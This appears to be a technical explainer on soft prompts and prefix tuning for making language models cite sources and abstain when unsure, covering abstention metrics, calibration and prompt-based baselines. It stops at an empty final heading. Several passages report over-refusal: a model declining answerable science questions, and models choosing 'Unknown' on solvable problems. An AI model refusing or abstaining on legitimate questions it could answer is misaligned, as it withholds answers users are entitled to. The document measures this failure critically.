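# Soft prompts and prefix tuning to make language models cite sources and abstain when uncertain

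## What soft prompts are, and what citing and abstaining require

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that a developer adds before a language model's input to change how the model responds, without changing the model's own weights. Prefix tuning is a similar method that adds trained vectors at every layer of the model, not just at the input. Both methods were first developed to adapt one large model to many tasks without retraining the whole model for each. Some researchers have since used them to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. They hope a few trained vectors can make a model rely on the documents it receives, cite them, and decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. Published experiments mostly test whether models decline to answer, with little testing of citation, and they use open models of 13 billion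 parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

### Trained vectors in place of words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. Each position has a key and a value, and other positions receive more of its value when they match its key well. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that control all these steps. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed while something is added to the input or the internal activations.

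A frozen model receives a hand-written instruction such as "say I don't know if unsure" as a few embeddings from a fixed vocabulary table, so anyone who wants a better instruction has to try other words. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) instead uses a soft prompt, whose vectors don't have to correspond to words. The soft prompt is an $l$-by-$d$ matrix $P$, where $l$ is the number of vectors and $d$ is the width of the model's embeddings. If the question has $n$ tokens, its embeddings form an $n$-by-$d$ matrix $X$. The model receives the stacked matrix $[P; X]$, with $l+n$ rows, and processes it like any longer text.

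Gradient descent finds the numbers in $P$. The developer collects pairs of an input and the output $y$ that the model ought to give, puts the current $P$ in front of the input, and measures how improbable the model finds the wanted output:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid P, X, y_{<t})$$

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing these slopes, then gives the direction to change each number in $P$ to lower the loss. The training program takes a small step in that direction, $P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial P$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, usually with 100 vectors. The example outputs determine what the finished prompt does. To train abstention, a developer makes "I don't know" the wanted output for some of the questions, and choosing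 the right questions is much of the difficulty.

The tests used Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning (retraining every weight) on the small models and matched it at 11 billion parameters. A five-vector prompt for that largest model holds 20,480 numbers. Soft prompts did much better than hand-written ones. A T5 model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 working from written instructions and examples, although GPT-3 was more than 220 times larger. Prompt length and starting values mattered considerably for the smaller models and hardly at all for the largest, so a weak result on a small model may be little evidence of how a large one would perform.

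The trained vectors are hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each vector, they found tight clusters of similar words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but nothing resembling an instruction. A developer can therefore learn what rule a soft prompt applies only by testing it, not by inspecting its vectors.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained $l$ extra pairs of keys and values at each layer of the model. All later tokens can attend to these pairs as if $l$ more tokens stood at the front. The loss is the same as for a soft prompt. Updating the prefix directly proved unstable, so during training they used an auxiliary neural network to generate it from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network. For GPT-2 Medium, a prefix came to about 250,000 numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model's 345 million parameters.

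Those extra layers helped on a task of turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. A version with ten trained vectors at the input layer only, in effect a soft prompt, scored 62.2, and twenty vectors did no better. These results come from GPT-2 Medium, though, which is very small, and given what Lester and colleagues found about scale, the gap could well narrow on larger models.

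Li and Liang also judged prefix tuning more faithful than full fine-tuning when training data are scarce. This bears on grounding, which means keeping every claim in an answer within what the supplied documents support. With only 100 or 200 training examples, a fully fine-tuned model described a coffee shop's customer rating as low when the table gave it as average, while the prefix-tuned model reported it correctly. The evidence is a handful of sample outputs, and they had not trained for faithfulness.

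### What each method trains, stores and needs

The usual alternative to a soft prompt is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trained correction, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. Because $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, they contain few numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ for a correction of rank $r$. With rank 8 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that makes 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a 2023 survey of such methods by Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, reports that LoRA typically trains only 0.01 to 0.5% as many parameters as the model has, yet changes about 30% of the model's parameters. A soft prompt changes none of the model's own weights. It adds some computation at run time because it makes the input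 slightly longer, whereas LoRA adds no delay.

| Method | What training adjusts | What the developer stores | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instruction | Nothing; a person revises the wording | A line of text | Any text interface |
| Soft prompt | $l \times d$ numbers at the input layer | One small matrix per task | The embedding layer |
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values for $l$ positions at every layer | One set of keys and values per task | The attention layers |
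| LoRA adapter | Two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix | Those matrices | The weights |

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, list the sizes for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Full fine-tuning trains 12.3 billion parameters, a LoRA variant 148 million, and their 40-vector soft prompt 1.16 million. (Forty vectors as wide as those in the T5 experiment would need only 163,840 numbers, so the last figure probably counts something besides the prompt itself.)

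The access column matters most in practice. Training a soft prompt requires direct access to the embedding layer, so Siddiqui and colleagues worked only with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Using a finished prompt requires the same access, because its vectors don't correspond to words a user could type. Someone who reaches a model through a chat window or a text-only programming interface can only write instructions. Outsiders therefore can't use soft prompts with the leading commercial models unless the companies that own them offer the service.

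Where access exists, one copy of the model can serve many tasks at once because soft prompts are small enough to put a different matrix in front of each user's question. A service could attach an abstaining prompt to medical queries but not to requests for poems. Freezing the model may also help a trained behaviour carry over to new subjects. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested on six other datasets. On textbook questions, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) against 54.3 for full fine-tuning, but it did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on two of the six datasets.

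### Citing, abstaining and refusing

A model that cites its sources must stay within them and also attach to each statement a pointer to the passage that supports it. Researchers score this by citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that contribute support). An answer can misreport every source it cites even if it has a citation after each sentence, and a well-grounded answer can have no citations at all.

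Abstention also covers several behaviours. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and sorts the reasons for it by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values.

A model asked for an obscure person's birthday, with no documents to consult, should abstain if it hasn't learned the date. A large model may have learned a date that a small one did not, so the examples for training this kind of abstention have to come from testing the particular model on each question.

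When documents are supplied, the model should abstain if they do not contain the answer, even if it could have answered from memory. The correct behaviour depends on the question and the documents, so one set of human labels can serve for any model. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Pass Once* that a frozen model answers confidently when its context holds no answer. Yet the model's internal activations seem to reflect that the answer is missing. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a signal fitted to those activations made the right decision 83% of the time, and lost less than three points on datasets it was not fitted to. It performed better than asking the model whether its documents were sufficient.

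Refusing a harmful request has little to do with either. A model may know how to make a poison, but it should decline because of the harm its answer could do. Wen and colleagues point out that confidence scores are a poor guide to whether a question can be answered or whether answering it is acceptable. An experiment that trains one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence about the others.

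### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silence

Whether a model scores better by abstaining depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ points on average, which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Most benchmarks set no penalty, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps hallucination persist.

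In selective prediction, the system scores each answer and shows only those that pass a threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the standard terms. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is usually the error rate on those questions. Moving the threshold trades coverage against risk, and plotting the two at each setting gives a risk-coverage curve. On ImageNet, a large photo-labelling test, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the cases. A label counted as right if it was among the system's five best guesses. A prompt that makes a model say "I don't know" has no threshold to move, so it gives only one point on this plot and is harder to compare with a system that answers more or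 less often.

An invented example shows why that matters. A system answers ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. It could instead abstain on five of them, either by choosing the five at random or by withholding the five answers with the lowest scores.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers per question asked | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 6 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
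| Silent on five at random (typical result) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 60% |
| Silent on the five lowest scores | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 80% |

Abstaining on a random half of the questions halves the hallucinations on average, even though it involves no judgement about which answers are wrong. A system that abstained on all ten questions would never hallucinate. A lower hallucination rate is therefore informative only when reported with coverage or with the number of correct answers lost by abstaining.

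OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. The newer model did far better than that, so it abstained largely on questions it would have got wrong, though some of the gap may come from differences in what the two models know.

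Even well-targeted abstention usually prevents some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

A leaderboard can mislead in the same way. In a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. A model that small probably achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question, rather than by knowing more than its rivals. In a later edition, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, had the lowest rate.

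### Whether the scores can be trusted

Dropping the low-scored answers worked in the invented example because right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that tendency as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. Suppose the ten answers, from highest score to lowest, are: right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 75%.

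Calibration concerns the size of the scores, where AUROC looks only at their order. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. To measure the shortfall, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

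$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 answers are sorted into three bins by confidence, and each bin's gap is the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy. The first bin has 20 answers with a mean confidence of 0.25, and five are right, so the gap is zero. The second has 30 answers with a mean confidence of 0.50, and 12 are right, so the gap is 0.10. The third has 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 35 are right, so the gap is 0.20. The error is the average gap weighted by bin size, $0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.13$, and the overconfident top bin accounts for 0.10 of it.

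A system can have good calibration and poor AUROC, or the reverse. Of these 100 answers, 52 are right, so a system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.52 would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 50%, and no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Halving every score in a well-calibrated system would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than bad ranking. Guo and colleagues found that rescaling with a single fitted number worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets, but rescaling can't improve AUROC if it preserves the order of the scores.

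Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model declines a request it could properly have served. It includes needless abstention on questions the model could have answered correctly and false refusal of harmless requests. Wen and colleagues give a common formula, which is the share of questions the system abstained on among those that human labels mark as ones to answer. The invented questions are all answerable in principle, so the formula gives 50% whether the five abstentions fell at random or on the lowest scores. Counting only the six questions that the system would have got right gives 50% for the random abstentions and 33% for those on the lowest scores. The second count is fairer to a model that declines because it does not know, but it requires a record of what the model would have answered.

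False refusal can be severe in strong models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the benchmarking company Vals AI first let an older model answer the questions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures instead, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The overall score across the company's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

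## How a trained prefix changes what a frozen model does

A prefix doesn't change the model's weights, so it can act only through attention. Its effect on a single attention computation can be derived in a few lines of algebra, but its effect over dozens of layers is harder to work out, and researchers still disagree about it.

### One attention head with a prefix

A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. To update a position with current vector $x$, a head computes a query from $x$ and scores it against the key at every position it can attend to. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total to get weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values at those positions.

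Let $a_j$ be the exponentiated score of text position $j$, which has value $v_j$, and let $b_i$ be the exponentiated score of prefix vector $i$, which has value $u_i$. Write $A$ for the sum of the $a_j$ and $B$ for the sum of the $b_i$. With the prefix in place, the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_i b_i u_i}{A+B} \;=\; \frac{A}{A+B}\cdot\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{A} \;+\; \frac{B}{A+B}\cdot\frac{\sum_i b_i u_i}{B}$$

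The fraction $\sum_j a_j v_j / A$ is what the head would have produced with no prefix at all. If $\lambda(x) = B/(A+B)$ stands for the share of attention that the prefix takes, then

$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda(x)) \times \text{attention over the text} + \lambda(x) \times \text{attention over the prefix}$$

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* to show how closely prefix tuning resembles methods that insert small trained modules into a model.

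Suppose an attention head attends to two text positions with exponentiated scores of 6 and 4, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix vector with an exponentiated score of about 4.29 gives the prefix 30% of the attention, because 4.29 is 30% of the new total, 14.29. The text weights shrink to 0.42 and 0.28, but their ratio is still 1.5. If the two text values are 10 and 0, the head's output is 6 without the prefix. A prefix value of 2 moves the output towards 2, to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$.

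The share $\lambda(x)$ depends on the query, so a prefix can have a strong effect at some positions and almost none at others. This matters for abstention, where the same vectors have to change the responses to some questions but not to others.

Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective*, found the same split for soft prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, vectors at the front cannot attend to the text after them, so a soft prompt's keys and values at each layer are the same for every question. It is therefore equivalent to a prefix whose deeper vectors the model computes itself. A hand-written instruction at the front works the same way, except that its vectors must also come from the vocabulary. Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to soft prompts and written instructions.

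### Drawing out skills and adding new ones

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, concluded from this arithmetic that a prefix can draw out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it new ones. Within a layer, a prefix can only add a bias to a head's output and cannot change which parts of the text the head favours. Full fine-tuning can change this because it can alter the weights that produce queries and keys. With one prefix vector, the bias always points in the same direction and only its size varies. More vectors allow more directions, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra directions went largely unused.

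They tested the idea on small transformers that they had trained from scratch on lists of digits.

| What the model had learned | What the prefix was meant to produce | Accuracy with the prefix | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% with full fine-tuning |
| Four tasks at random: sort up, sort down, add one, add two | One chosen task every time | 90–98% | 22–25% before tuning |
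| The same four tasks | Sort up, then add one | 93% | 0% before tuning |
| The same four tasks | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 0–1% | 92% with a LoRA adapter |

The LoRA adapter in the last row had exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few. On the four known tasks, the prefix probably succeeded by selecting which task the model performed. The model seems to compute all four answers in parallel, and its later feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then selects one. In plots by Petrov and colleagues, the unprefixed model's activations had no visible relation to the task it was about to perform, but with a prefix they formed a separate cluster for each task.

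These models are tiny, and most have a single layer. In a deeper model, the biased output of one layer is the input to the next, where it changes both queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues analysed two layers and found that a prefix in the first can change the attention pattern of the second. The change is still narrower than fine-tuning allows, because each new term in the attention scores depends on only one text position. The prefix can make a later head favour certain kinds of word but cannot give it a new way of comparing two words.

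Researchers disagree about how much that matters in a large model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes changed the attention patterns of modern language models considerably but still performed badly. They conclude that fixed attention patterns may explain failures in shallow networks but not in deep ones.

### Prompts that can compute anything

Several theorems appear to contradict the idea that a prefix only selects among existing skills. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that a transformer exists that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right soft prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Their result for sequence-to-sequence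 functions requires a depth proportional to the sequence length. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

The 2023 proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a huge but finite number of possible functions, and numbers them. It then constructs a transformer that contains every one of these functions, and the prompt gives the number of the one to run. The prompt is therefore still selecting a skill that was built into the model. The same paper describes simple datasets that an ordinary single transformer layer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length.

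Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that training is not guaranteed to find the special weights such proofs rely on. Their own theorem covers a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, where the prompt supplies all the information. Each of the prompt's $n$ vectors encodes an example input and its desired output, and attention averages the outputs of the examples nearest to the query.

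Reducing the approximation error requires a longer prefix. For functions of bounded slope on a domain with $d$ dimensions, the error with $n$ prefix vectors shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, so halving it takes about four times as many vectors in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten. Answering arbitrary questions presumably involves far more than ten dimensions, so a prompt of 40 or 100 vectors would have to rely on what the model has already learned.

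### Trained vectors against the best possible text

Soft prompts can steer a model in ways that text prompts cannot. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions. When they instead varied a single trained vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins with biases anywhere from 0 to 1, then looked for a six-symbol prompt to prepare the network for a coin with a bias of 0.2. There are only 64 such prompts with two symbols, so they tried them all. None was good enough, but a soft prompt of six vectors gave the best predictions mathematically possible.

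Six flips are too few because an ideal predictor that has seen $k$ heads in six flips estimates the chance of another head as $(k+1)/8$, so the closest it can get to 0.2 is 0.25. Its estimate also remains uncertain and keeps changing as new flips arrive.

Soft prompts failed on a different target, in which each sequence came from one of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Even with 25 vectors, no prompt reached the best possible predictions, though full fine-tuning and LoRA both did. Genewein and colleagues explain this by treating a prompt as evidence. More evidence usually narrows the network's estimate to one bias, and it can't easily split that estimate between two separate values with nothing between them.

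A prompt for abstaining when uncertain may avoid this problem, even though it has to leave both answering and declining open until the model has read the question. A large model has presumably been trained on plenty of text by people who answer what they know and admit what they don't. If it has learned to imitate such people, the prompt only needs to select that one pattern, and prompting works well in that case.

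Finding the best text prompt is also NP-hard, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also proved that if a transformer can't solve a long task unaided, a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not help. A prompt much longer than the task will probably make the model give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the task's avoids both problems.

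Genewein and colleagues expect trained soft prompts to outperform written ones even in the largest models, provided there are enough training examples. However, their evidence comes from experiments with one-layer networks and coin flips, and the advantage exists only if training finds good vectors.

### Sensitivity to learning rate and length

Training often fails to find them. *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) describes experiments in which a 3-billion-parameter T5 model was trained to follow instructions on 707 tasks and tested on 119 unseen ones. The model was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. The experiments varied the prompt length and the learning rate, or step size, and tried prefix tuning with and without the auxiliary network that Li and Liang had used for stability. Selected results show how differently the two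 methods behaved.

| Method | Rate 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 8 vectors | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Soft prompt, 256 vectors | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 9.0 |
| Prefix, 64 vectors, no auxiliary network | 12.2 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| Prefix, 64 vectors, with auxiliary network | 37.4 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Prefix, 128 vectors, with auxiliary network | 27.7 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 22.1 | 21.1 |

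Soft prompts scored near 16 in all but one setting, and He concluded that the prompts had learned nothing useful. Prefix tuning scored between 0 and 41.6, compared with 47.1 for the best LoRA adapter and 47.8 for full fine-tuning. The scores near zero came from unstable runs that ended with the model producing empty answers.

The flat line for soft prompts is probably a failure of training more than a limit of the method. Lester and colleagues had matched full fine-tuning with soft prompts on a larger T5 model, but they trained for 30,000 steps. The experiment by He trained for only about 2,200 (four passes over about 70,700 examples in batches of 128) and used one prompt for hundreds of tasks. Even so, a developer who trains a soft prompt to abstain and sees no effect can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the ability or the settings were wrong.

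The auxiliary network helped most at low learning rates. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest that the network helps because it generates each prefix vector's key and value together. This gives the key and value a shared structure, so training needs fewer examples to learn a good prefix.

Longer prefixes don't reliably help either. In the table, 128 vectors did worse than 64 at every rate except the highest. Li and Liang found that performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 vectors for summarising and ten for describing tables, then dipped slightly.

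### Moving the prefix out of attention

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues dispute the role of fixed attention patterns and attribute prefix tuning's limits to the way attention is split between prefix and text. The two shares add up to one, so a prefix strong enough to change the output also reduces the text's influence. If every position scored equally, a 32-vector prefix would take half of the attention in front of a 32-token question and about 1% in front of 3,200 tokens of documents. Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but scores high enough for long inputs may take too much attention from short ones. A prompt meant to keep answers within supplied documents would face this problem, since documents make the input long and vary in length.

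Their redesign leaves attention over the text at full strength and adds a separate term:

$$\text{output} = \text{attention over the text} + \phi(q)^{\top} M$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\phi$ is a simple fixed function and $M$ is a trained matrix that replaces the prefix vectors. The added term still depends on the query, but its size no longer depends on the text's length.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three classification benchmarks with two open models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, using one training example per class. The redesign scored 29.4 percentage points higher on average than ordinary prefix tuning and 8.1 higher than LoRA. On BIG-Bench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, Llama 2 scored 21.3% with a prefix, 67.4% with LoRA and 71.2% with the redesign. Full fine-tuning scored only 38.8%, so training on so few examples may exaggerate the redesign's advantage. The redesign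 also beat LoRA on a larger test with 50,000 examples of mathematical reasoning.

Like a prefix, the redesign cannot change which text positions a head weights most heavily within a layer. Its success therefore supports the view that this limit isn't what holds prefix tuning back in large models. But $M$ is also more flexible than a set of prefix vectors, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from ending the trade-off. Wang and colleagues did not test citation or abstention.

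### Missing facts and hidden uncertainty

None of this theory explains how a short prefix could supply facts that the model never learned. The prefix is the same for every question, so it would have to store every such fact in its few vectors. It could hold a handful, as Hsu and Lai's prompts hold examples, but the 2023 universality paper proved that, for a single layer, the number of trained values must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples a prompt memorises. If a model doesn't know an obscure person's birthday, the most a general-purpose prefix can usefully do is make the model decline to answer.

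Abstaining is a more promising use for a prefix, because it may only require selecting a behavior the frozen model already has. Luo and colleagues found that a frozen model's activations reflect whether the documents it is given contain the answer. Where a model has such a signal, a prefix could bias the later layers toward "I don't know" when the signal indicates that the answer is missing. Some experiments suggest that learned prompts can draw out a model's evaluation of its own answers.

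A trained prefix can also score well without using anything the frozen model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used trained prefixes to test what linguistic information GPT-2 carries, then repeated the test on a copy with random weights, which carries none. The prefix still scored well above chance on the copy, apparently because it had learned which answer was most common in the training data. A prompt trained to make a model abstain could similarly learn how often "I don't know" was the target output, or which topics it went with. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost as well as possible, but its performance fell rapidly on sequences longer than those used to train the prompt.

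Neither the theorems nor the training loss shows which of these a particular prompt has learned. The theorems concern whether suitable vectors exist, and the loss measures only how well the outputs match the examples. A prompt that makes a model decline whenever a name looks obscure could reach the same loss as one that responds to the model's own uncertainty. The two would differ only on questions where obscurity and uncertainty don't coincide, such as when the model can correctly give an obscure person's birthday or can't give a famous person's.

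## What hand-written instructions to abstain achieve

A written instruction is the easiest way to make a model abstain. Anyone can read it, change a word and test it again within minutes, and it needs no training data or access to the model's weights. A soft prompt has none of these advantages, so it is worth training only if it chooses which questions to decline better than a good written instruction does. Most tests of written instructions add a line permitting "I don't know", offer it as an answer option, or state how the answers will be scored.

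### A line that permits "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the plain instruction to abstain on PopQA, a set of questions with known answers, mostly about obscure facts. After each abstention, they made the model guess so they could count the correct answers lost because of the instruction.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
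|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97.0% | 53.3% | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | With "I don't know" line | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | With "I don't know" line | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | With "I don't know" line | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 100% |

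With the instruction to abstain added, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. Abstaining at random would produce a gap of about zero. With the same instruction, the gap was 31 points for Gemini, so both commercial models abstained fairly selectively. The gap was less than one point for Llama, a small open model, which stopped answering almost entirely.

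Other researchers describe the plain instruction as a blunt control. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that an abstention prompt helped greatly on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varies how strongly its prompts encourage refusal and how many examples of refusal they include, to shift the overall refusal rate.

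Better instructions can achieve much more. The full I-CALM prompt contains a request to state confidence, a points scheme for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With that prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 45% of the questions. It kept 81% of its right answers and withheld 69% of its wrong ones, a gap of 49 points between the shares of right and wrong answers it kept. For GPT-5 mini, the gap rose to 44 points. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for confidence, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25% and its abstentions became less well targeted, so the request seems to prevent much of the needless abstention.

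Researchers have judged trained soft prompts against an appended "I don't know" line, which is easy to beat on a model like Llama 3 8B. The I-CALM prompt, which also took no training, is a much harder baseline.

### Offering "I don't know" as an option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding an abstention option to multiple-choice questions makes models decline questions they can answer, an effect they call abstention inflation. They gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO, and then the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer. With the third option, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, from 61.9% to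 23.2%. On ordinary four-option exam questions, adding a fifth option never lowered accuracy by more than 4.2 points.

Renaming the extra option from "Unknown" to "Cerulean" or "Triangular" had little effect, changing the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The choice was also stable, with the model selecting the extra option in all three reruns on 66% of the affected problems.

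When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the declined problems again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing alone gets 50% on a true-or-false problem, and a model that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed the rest would also score 66%, so the result is weaker evidence of ability than they take it to be. The abstentions were fairly selective. Accuracy on the problems that the models still answered works out at about 91%, up from 79%, and wrong answers fell from about 21% of all problems to 6%. The option reduced right answers by 20 percentage points and wrong ones by 15, which is a good trade whenever a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

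Another reason for caution is that "Unknown" is a valid logical answer in FLD and FOLIO, meaning that the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may choose it, which would be a reasoning error and not an abstention. Consistent with this, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these choices to the problem being unanswerable, and they made them more often as proofs got longer. But missed proofs can't fully explain these choices, since the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

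Ling and colleagues also argue that the correct answer remains inside the model until late in the computation. Their most direct evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. In 40.6% of the cases of abstention inflation, a separate classifier found that the conclusion of the reasoning trace had reached the correct label before the model answered "Unknown". The classifier is imprecise. When the models did not have the "Unknown" option, it failed to recover the correct label from 34.4% of traces, although the models had answered only about 21% of those problems wrongly.

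They then looked inside Olmo 3 7B, an open model, by converting each layer's activations into word probabilities. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers, and most strongly in the instruction-tuned version. This is consistent with a late override, but the curves track the word "Unknown", not the correct answer. They also looked nearly identical for needless abstentions and for problems the model got wrong anyway.

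The effect was smaller in larger instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, a family of open Google models. Soft-prompt experiments usually use small instruction-tuned models, so if a trained prompt is tested in this format, caution caused by the format could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

### Treating a changed answer as doubt

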